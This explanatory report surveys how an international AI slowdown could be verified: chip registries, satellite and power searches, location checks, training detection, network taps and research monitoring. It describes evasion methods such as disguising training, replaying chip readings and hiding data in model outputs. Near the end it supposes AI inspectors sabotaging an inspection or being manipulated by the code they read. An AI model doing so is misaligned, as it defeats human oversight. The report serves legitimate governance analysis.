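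According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million AI chips, 78% of those it counted, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. But it matched only 15% of all chips to particular data centers, in a search limited to large sites. Inspectors with access to company books would do much better.

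A count that covered 99% of 20.2 million chips would still miss 202,000, more than enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within a day.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention goes to watching chips inspectors already know about and less to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They rate each method by the size of site at which it fails, while Scher and Thiergart consider how soon governments could use it. This table combines their judgments with the state of the technology in late 2026.

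| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable at once if the host country consents | Covers only declared sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible while there are so few factories | Chips could disappear in transit |
| Location checks by signal delay | In limited commercial use | Depends on a secret key inside each chip |
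| Satellite searches | Usable now for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Unreliable for smaller sites |
| Electricity records | Usable if power companies cooperate | Small sites resemble ordinary businesses |
| Informants and interviews | Usable at once | Less useful when few people know the secret |

### Searching for undeclared sites

Suppose a country wanted to hide 10,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 7 megawatts (MW). The other server components bring the total to about 10 MW, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, and cooling and electrical losses might add another 2 or 3 MW. Over a year, the site would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes.

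That is a modest amount of power for an industrial site. An aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, and 137 American cryptocurrency mines have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The amount of electricity a site uses would therefore be weak evidence that it holds AI chips.

The building is more revealing, because a small building with a lot of cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. The 10,000 chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, but removing 10 MW of heat would require an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

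This clue disappears as sites get smaller:

| H100s | Power without cooling | Cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than this |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of other businesses |

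Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result fits what one would expect from the cooling equipment. Infrared images can also reveal heat, but a megawatt of heat from a data center looks much like a megawatt from a hospital. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the country's airspace.

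Electricity records can also help find data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. A search that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 honest businesses would produce 500 false leads, far more than the 20 special inspections a year that the MIRI draft normally allows. The records may also be unreliable if the government hiding a data center controls the power company.

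Purchases and informants can also reveal a secret site, which needs transformers, cooling equipment and network cables as well as chips, and people to install and run them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is over 99% if 500 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. Programs that protect and reward informants would therefore help most against large sites, which satellites can already find.

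Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s if nobody had tried to hide them. They think deliberate concealment could keep even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s from being found, though the largest would be difficult to hide. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The most plausible worry is therefore a hidden site of around 1,000 chips, which could still complete a forbidden run in about a month. Newer chips make such a site harder to find because they do more work per watt. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice the arithmetic of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power, so a B200 site would draw roughly 40% less power than an H100 site with the same capacity.

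### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification means technical checks that an AI chip is where its owner says it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers methods based on signal delay the most promising. A check takes four steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
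3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
4. The server turns the time between question and answer into a maximum distance.

The last step works because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In general, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150*t* km. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km, but a cautious inspector would use the 1,500 km limit because radio signals can travel faster than signals in fiber.

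Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought a chip that it may not send to China. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a request and receives its answer 10 milliseconds later. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, too far for a signal to get there and back in that time, so the chip can't be there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses a similar case.

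Suppose the same chip responds after 20 milliseconds because the network is busy. The limit grows to 3,000 km, far enough to include Hong Kong and much of southern China, although the chip hasn't moved. Response time can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. So the buyer should have to show that the chip is close to a permitted server, and repeated failure should lead to an inspection rather than an automatic penalty.

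Several servers can narrow the location further, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented cloud computer by checking its response times against 11 false locations around the world. The times ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true one.

Supporters often quote much finer accuracy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km), good enough to identify the country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Only the maximum distance follows from physics. These finer estimates also depend on how networks normally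 behave, and a dishonest owner could distort them by adding delay.

Neither figure is precise enough to distinguish a declared data center from a secret one across town. Inspectors would need a server very close to the declared chips to do that. A round trip of a tenth of a millisecond means a chip is within 15 km of the server, and shorter round trips narrow the area further.

The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and another device could then respond in its place. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and in small tests their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests protecting the key better. It also describes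 a way to keep locations private, in which the chip measures its own distance from the server and reports only that it is inside a permitted area.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who is using a chip, because a customer in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. It also wouldn't reveal what the chip is computing, which requires the separate checks described in the next section. Location checks can't find unregistered chips, although a registered chip that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit.

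A location verification system should be fairly cheap to set up. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need to issue an update to the chips' built-in software, and fewer than 500 landmark servers could make the system accurate worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could periodically ask exporters or users to run a check.

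### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced American chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post by the blogger Rehman (2026), quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

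The department could accept site inspections or statements from companies instead of a check based on signal delay, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. Rehman objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The department could fix this weakness when it writes the detailed rules.

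The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. Still, the company already sells chips that can report their location, so it is hard to believe that tracking is infeasible.

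Nvidia has also warned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers by quoting a clause under which the Act does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a set area). The clause should reassure foreign buyers, but it also means the Act only helps officials detect a diverted chip, not disable it.

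In early December the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defense bill. Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) lists the Act as one of three export control bills in the package, and reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. If it becomes law this month and the negotiated text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement might not start until December 2027.

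On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving the identity and location of chips to BIS auditors. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the announcement marked a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

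The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or what will happen to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips. This limit may be due more to how Nvidia built the tool than to what older chips can do, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s.

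Both the Act and Nvidia's tool would help enforce American export rules, but they wouldn't be enough for a slowdown that China joined. The Act doesn't cover chips inside the United States, which China would also want to count. China is also unlikely to accept measurements from servers that Nvidia or the American government controls, so the two countries would need landmark servers that both trust. In July, Beijing denounced the Act and the two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

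### The hardest gaps

Chips sold before tracking began are the most immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unexplained after a thorough search of ownership records. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret data center anyone could have built, and it is very high. Most of these chips probably belong to small companies and universities with nothing to hide. Governments could reduce the number of unexplained chips by buying old chips or letting owners register them without penalty.

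If governments track all new chips, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, and it shrinks as chips break. But it may still become more dangerous. Suppose that each year a tenth of the hidden chips fail while better algorithms triple what each remaining chip can do. The stock could do 2.7 times as much after one year and about 7 times as much after two. The search for hidden chips therefore has to make progress early, or the agreement has to slow algorithmic research as well.

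Chips made in China are harder to count. Chinese factories make AI chips without the most advanced lithography machines, so inspectors can learn less about those factories from ASML's records. They can find out how many chips the factories produce only if China cooperates or spies succeed. China makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but Epoch AI's upper estimate for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's output, would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents for every 5 million that Nvidia makes. If China under-reported that by a tenth, it would hide 20,000, twice as many as in the example above.

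Inspectors at Chinese factories could count wafers and finished chips, and memory makers' records would provide a check as long as Huawei needs foreign memory. China would surely demand the same access to factories that supply American companies. To turn a count of wafers into a count of chips, inspectors need to know what share of a factory's chips work, which chipmakers keep as a trade secret. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, which may be harder than counting chips.

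Consumer hardware is the hardest gap for a registry to close. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. About six of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards equal one H100 in raw arithmetic speed, so a room with 100 of them would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s. But the gaming cards would train a large model much less efficiently than H100s, because they have less memory and slower connections to one another.

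Gamers own many millions of such cards, and registering all of them would be expensive and intrusive. Watching for bulk purchases and requiring registration only of large collections would be more sensible. This would miss small groups with a few dozen cards, but they are unlikely to build a frontier model unless algorithms improve a great deal. If so few cards could train a dangerous model, counting AI chips would no longer be enough to enforce a pause.

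## Checking what computers and research teams are used for

A registry can show where 100,000 H100s are, but not whether they are running a chatbot or training its successor. Inspectors could find out by reading everything on the machines, but no owner would agree to that. Code, training data and weights are a developer's most valuable secrets, and the machines may also hold customers' conversations or military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure.

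The owner can easily show that its chips ran a permitted model, but to show that they did nothing else, it must account for all their time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It succeeds if the owner's log leaves too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run.

A training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. If a site with 10,000 H100s leaves 1% of its hours unexplained, those hours are enough for a forbidden run after about 290 days. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it takes 29 days. Inspectors therefore need to account for a larger share of the hours at larger sites.

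Six methods could make a false log harder to sustain:

| Method | What it measures | What the inspector sees | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the site | Short fingerprints of the data | Data that doesn't match its fingerprint or the declared work |
| Workload classification | Power, electric current or built-in chip readings | The readings | A pattern typical of training, or unlike anything declared |
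| Connection limits | The capacity of links between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | A faster link or an extra cable |
| Snapshots and re-running | Model weights at various moments | Fingerprints, and whether a re-run matches | A snapshot that fits no declared run |
| A jointly trusted data center | Declared code, data and models | A pass or a fail | A result that the center can't reproduce |
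| Checks built into chips | The software and models each chip runs | Signed reports | A missing report, or one that shows forbidden work |

### Recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. A network tap, a device on the cable, can record that exchange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests placing taps between chips and comparing the traffic with the owner's declaration. Owners could add some versions to existing machines, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The paper lists as unsolved how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

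Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, start with an easier place, the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Their design works like this:

1. A gateway device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.
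2. The device computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

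Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The inspector needs to check only a small number of records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles.

Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far less than the 100 gigabits per second that a typical link at the edge of a data center carries. However, others have built similar packet-cleaning equipment that runs at that higher speed.

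The main weakness is that a model's own answers can carry hidden data. Re-runs rarely match the original exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also works only if no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and it stops the removal of results from forbidden work but not the work itself.

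### Telling training from ordinary use

Training follows a recognizable pattern. In each step, the chips compute a change to the weights and apply it, and in large runs they also pause their calculations to exchange results. Answering users' questions doesn't change the weights. In 2026, researchers tested four ways to detect the difference, three of them on real chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe, but its detector is trained only on permitted work and flags anything else. *Detecting AI Training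 in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole data center.

| Test | Scale | Main result | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
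| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes | 87% within a day |

Built-in readings are the cheapest, since the chips already produce them, but they pass through software the owner controls, so the owner could replay old readings while the chip does something else. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-proof readings, which don't yet exist. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access to every chip and probably a permanent presence at the site.

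Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. A violator who used it and escaped detection at first would need almost twice as long to finish, giving inspectors more time to find the run by other means.

Kimpson's detector has the best results, partly because nobody has to guess how a violator might cheat. But it depends entirely on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added forbidden training to that recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and regularly test the detector with training they run themselves.

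False alarms could be the bigger practical problem. The detector raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting. A whole-site meter does this automatically and needs only two readings a second, though other machinery with a similar rhythm can set it off.

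Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) took measurements on A100 chips and found that a power meter alone might not rule out hidden work equal to all the work the machine could do openly. This is because the energy used per operation varies widely with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% of the machine's capacity. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a week.

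Classification is therefore most useful for deciding when to look more closely. It can't distinguish an approved training run from a forbidden one of the same kind, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and ordinary use may come to look more alike.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of watching for it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Sending text out of a group takes little capacity. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the whole group sends about one megabyte a second.

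Training across groups needs far more bandwidth. The updates for a model with 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A link that carries ten megabytes a second would take more than five hours to send them once, but large training runs normally exchange updates about once a second.

This method is one of the least intrusive because inspectors would see cables and switches but no code. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and continued monitoring. They propose a design but report no field test.

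Better methods of distributed training could weaken the limit by reducing how often groups of chips need to communicate. A single group of 128 H100s, at 40% utilization, could also complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without any outside connection. Smaller groups would be safer, but the largest models might not run well on them.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests a more permanent solution, which is to make chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. Some companies already sell chips specialized for running models. These would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might train models on them anyway, so designers would have to deliberately prevent it.

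### Saving snapshots and re-running parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training itself. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it is holding in memory. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, including the data, the code and copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would then take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run each one belongs to. To check that the record is genuine, they would start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether they arrive at the next copy.

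Repeating a few randomly chosen parts of the recorded work can reveal that a developer invented some of it. If a share *s* of the record is invented, the chance that *k* random checks all miss the invented parts is at most (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*. *SciCheck* (2026) applies this formula to training runs by scientists. If 10% of a run is invented, 29 checks catch it at least 95% of the time.

The 29 checks in *SciCheck* took between one and four seconds of computing, but the models were small. If a developer trained a frontier model on 100,000 chips and saved a copy every hour, repeating 29 of those hours on 1,000 chips would take about four months. If the developer saved a copy every minute, repeating 29 minutes would take two days, but it would have to store 60 times as many copies.

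Re-runs also have to allow for rounding. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order often depends on how busy the machine is. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a re-run of a finished model can match the original bit for bit if the owner reports a list of key settings. That would also close most of the leak in the network design, because inspectors would no longer have to tolerate small differences. The result is harder to apply where companies use several kinds of chips and software. According to *DiFR* (2025), inspectors will probably still need statistical tests there.

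A genuine record of one run doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors still have to compare the declared runs with the total chip-hours. Shavit's snapshots are only as reliable as the software that takes them. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem that a developer might design code and data that pass the re-run check without being what they seem.

In principle, a cryptographic proof could replace re-running altogether. The developer would prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the contents. *OVIG* (2026) notes that such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

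### A jointly trusted data center

Whoever owns the computers that repeat the training could copy the developer's code and data. Harack and colleagues therefore want a data center that both sides have verified. Each side would examine the equipment, help guard the building and watch every cable that leaves it. The developer would send in encrypted material. The center would then re-run a sample of the training or test a model, and release only a pass or fail result.

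The center could be fairly small. To re-run a thousandth of the work of a million H100 chips, it would need about 1,000 of them, which would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices. The building, the guards and years of mutual inspection would probably cost more than the chips.

The hardest part is trusting the chips. A manufacturer could hide a flaw that makes a chip leak secrets or falsify results, and nobody could repair it afterward. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found no single inspection technique good enough against a highly capable adversary. They suggest that the center could use chips nobody fully trusts, provided that network taps control all outgoing data. Scher and Thiergart call jointly trusted computing "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list even small trusted clusters among the things still to be built.

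### Checks built into the chips

Some chips already have security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, and Confidential Computing, which shields data from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. With stronger versions of these features, a chip could keep a signed log of what it runs. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

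A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses a second processor beside the AI chip to run the checks. This processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A sealed case would protect both and might destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open it.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the framework as at an early design stage. The delay matters because the owner keeps the chip in its own building and has unlimited time to attack it. China would also have to trust security features designed by American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

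### Two plans that combine the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify an agreement without the others, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

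Harack and colleagues also combine methods with different weaknesses, but their main plan has two parts that depend on each other. Simple verification devices in ordinary data centers record what happens, and the jointly trusted center checks the records. As a worst case, they assume that developers can train across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses of AI.

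The six layers offer more protection against a single failure, but they are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors probably both need trusted clusters to analyze their data, so a flaw in those clusters could disable two layers at once. The Oxford plan is more realistic about small sites. Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would leave out a site with 1,000 H100s, even though such a site could carry out a forbidden run.

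The two teams largely agree about timing, though their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Miles Brundage worked on both reports. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

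The 2026 tests are real progress, but the largest on actual hardware involved eight chips at a time. An agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, logs, simple power meters and people willing to talk. These methods might be enough to expose a large training run at a declared site, where many people and machines are involved, but they would give much weaker evidence about smaller runs.

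### Research that needs few chips

Inspectors who look for large computations will miss much of the research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new methods in Llama 3 (a Meta model) and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft allows 16 H100s at an unmonitored site, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

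Scher lists four groups of mechanisms, 28 in all, that might help verify a ban on such research. Some of them do more to prevent violations than to detect them.

| Family | Examples | Research it could catch | Cost to privacy and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches | Secret teams, even with few chips | Low for whistleblowing, high for searches and surveillance |
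| Supervising declared organizations (12) | Code review, resident auditors, advance review of plans and papers | Forbidden work in known companies and laboratories | Delays permitted work and exposes unfinished ideas |
| Monitoring declared chips (5) | Review of training methods, filters on what people ask models to do | Large experiments and research by AI systems | Software reads users' requests |
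| Keeping tools out of reach (3) | Protecting algorithms, and models that can do AI research | None directly, since it prevents research | Less open publication and fewer open models |

Whistleblowing is among the most promising methods because it can reveal a project that leaves no physical trace, and it intrudes on few innocent people. Scher's proposal is modeled on the program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A state running a secret project would pay no such penalty, so the parties to an agreement would need a common fund for rewards. Informants would also need a secure and anonymous way to report and, in some countries, asylum for themselves and their families. Baker and colleagues want the reports to stay narrow and confidential so that the scheme doesn't become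 a way to steal secrets.

Interviews are practical because, by Scher's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Inspectors could ask them what they have worked on since the ban, with an official from their own country present to prevent abuse. The answers may reveal contradictions, but a well-prepared group could agree on a story.

Lie detectors would add little and could harm many people. Suppose ten of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80% of liars but also flags 10% of honest people. The test would flag eight violators and 999 innocent researchers. Scher accepts that the evidence for lie detectors is weak, and sees their results at most as a reason to investigate further.

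Searches can produce much stronger evidence, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve each warrant, which would limit both searches by foreigners without good cause and attempts by local officials to protect the people being investigated. Inspectors still need to know where to look, so searches work best after a tip.

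Inside declared companies, an AI system could do most of the checking. It could scan code, experiment logs and documents, and report only that a certain file contains a new training method. That would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. Proving that the software scans all the code, including work on a private laptop, would be difficult. Scher's stricter options therefore include monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure offices where they can't bring personal devices. Embedded evaluators could check whether the records match what the staff do.

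Reviewing the methods used in large training runs may be the most valuable check on experiments. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so a secret team eventually needs more chips to find out which of its ideas are useful. If inspectors check all large clusters, the team can't use its discovery there without showing it to them. Such reviews won't stop a team from making discoveries, but they could keep most of those discoveries from reaching a frontier model. A state with a large secret data center could avoid the check entirely.

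Very small groups could still escape notice, but a ban could reduce what they achieve. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. This guess is more plausible for companies and universities than for a government that has ordered its own scientists to break the rules.

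Checking research could harm science considerably. Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so cautious reviewers might block work on medicine or safety because it could also make AI more capable. Computer scientists often share unfinished code in public, and advance review would slow or end this practice. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression. An agreement could limit the damage by applying the most intrusive measures only to a short list of organizations, setting deadlines for reviewers and letting researchers appeal.

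### When AI systems do the research

At present a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips. This would seriously weaken the methods that are ready today. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, as assumed earlier, a team of five people supervising AI systems would have only about a 5% chance per year of including an informant.

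AI systems are also easy to copy and hard to find, especially if small models that run on ordinary computers become good enough to do AI research. An agreement could try to stop developers from building or sharing models with this ability. One of Scher's examples would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. But programmers are among the main users of AI, so such a rule would remove much of its commercial value. Evaluators also can't yet show that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

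Research by AI systems on monitored chips may be easier to supervise than research by people. The systems produce text and code that a filter can check, and people object less to constant surveillance of software than of scientists. Many companies already filter requests for dangerous uses and could filter requests for AI research too. It would be harder to convince a foreign inspector that the filter covers every request and that users can't disguise what they want. Running an AI system that does research takes relatively few chips, so the filter would also have to cover almost every cluster.

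Capable AI could help violators in other ways, for example by finding new disguises for training faster than inspectors learn to recognize them. Rahman and Tajdari worked on both disguising and detecting training over five rounds, and their detector remained weakest against some disguises it hadn't seen before. But AI can't remove the physical basis of the checks. Working out how to change a model's weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, and that computation uses energy however someone schedules it.

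Inspectors could use the same abilities. An AI system in a sealed facility could read all of a developer's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart think this could let inspectors check complicated claims without exposing secrets, if both sides can trust the system. Neither the United States nor China would readily trust a model that the other had trained. Each could supply its own, and a warning from either model would lead to a closer look, though this would produce more false alarms. The models would also have to resist manipulation by the code they read and have no goals that would lead them to sabotage the inspection.

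Developers might also train AI systems to refuse any work that violates an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research could probably achieve this for 2024 systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government with a model's weights could also train the refusal away.

AI would therefore help inspectors most at declared sites, where they can see the code and control the connections. It would help violators most at undeclared sites, where a small staff with a few thousand chips could do the work of a large laboratory. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for research limits. If governments wait to reach an agreement until AI research is fully automated, they will need technical checks from the first day. If they agree while the research still needs many people, they can rely on those people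 to reveal violations while engineers finish the checks.

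## Limiting what outsiders can buy, copy or steal

A hold-out is a company or country that does not join an agreed slowdown. Inspectors can't visit its laboratories, so the participants have to limit what the hold-out gets from participants. It can buy AI chips or the machines that make them, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal the stronger model. These limits also matter before any agreement exists, because a leader that slows down alone keeps its lead for longer if its followers have to do their own research.

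### How American chip controls changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military and human rights reasons for the first controls on AI chips. China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, and AI surveillance to track its citizens. The policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of the A100, the H100 and machines for making advanced chips |
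| October 2023 | A new performance limit catches the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule sets license requirements for chips worldwide |
| April and May 2025 | The Trump administration restricts Nvidia's weaker H20 and drops the Diffusion Rule |
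| July and August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict the rental of chips abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

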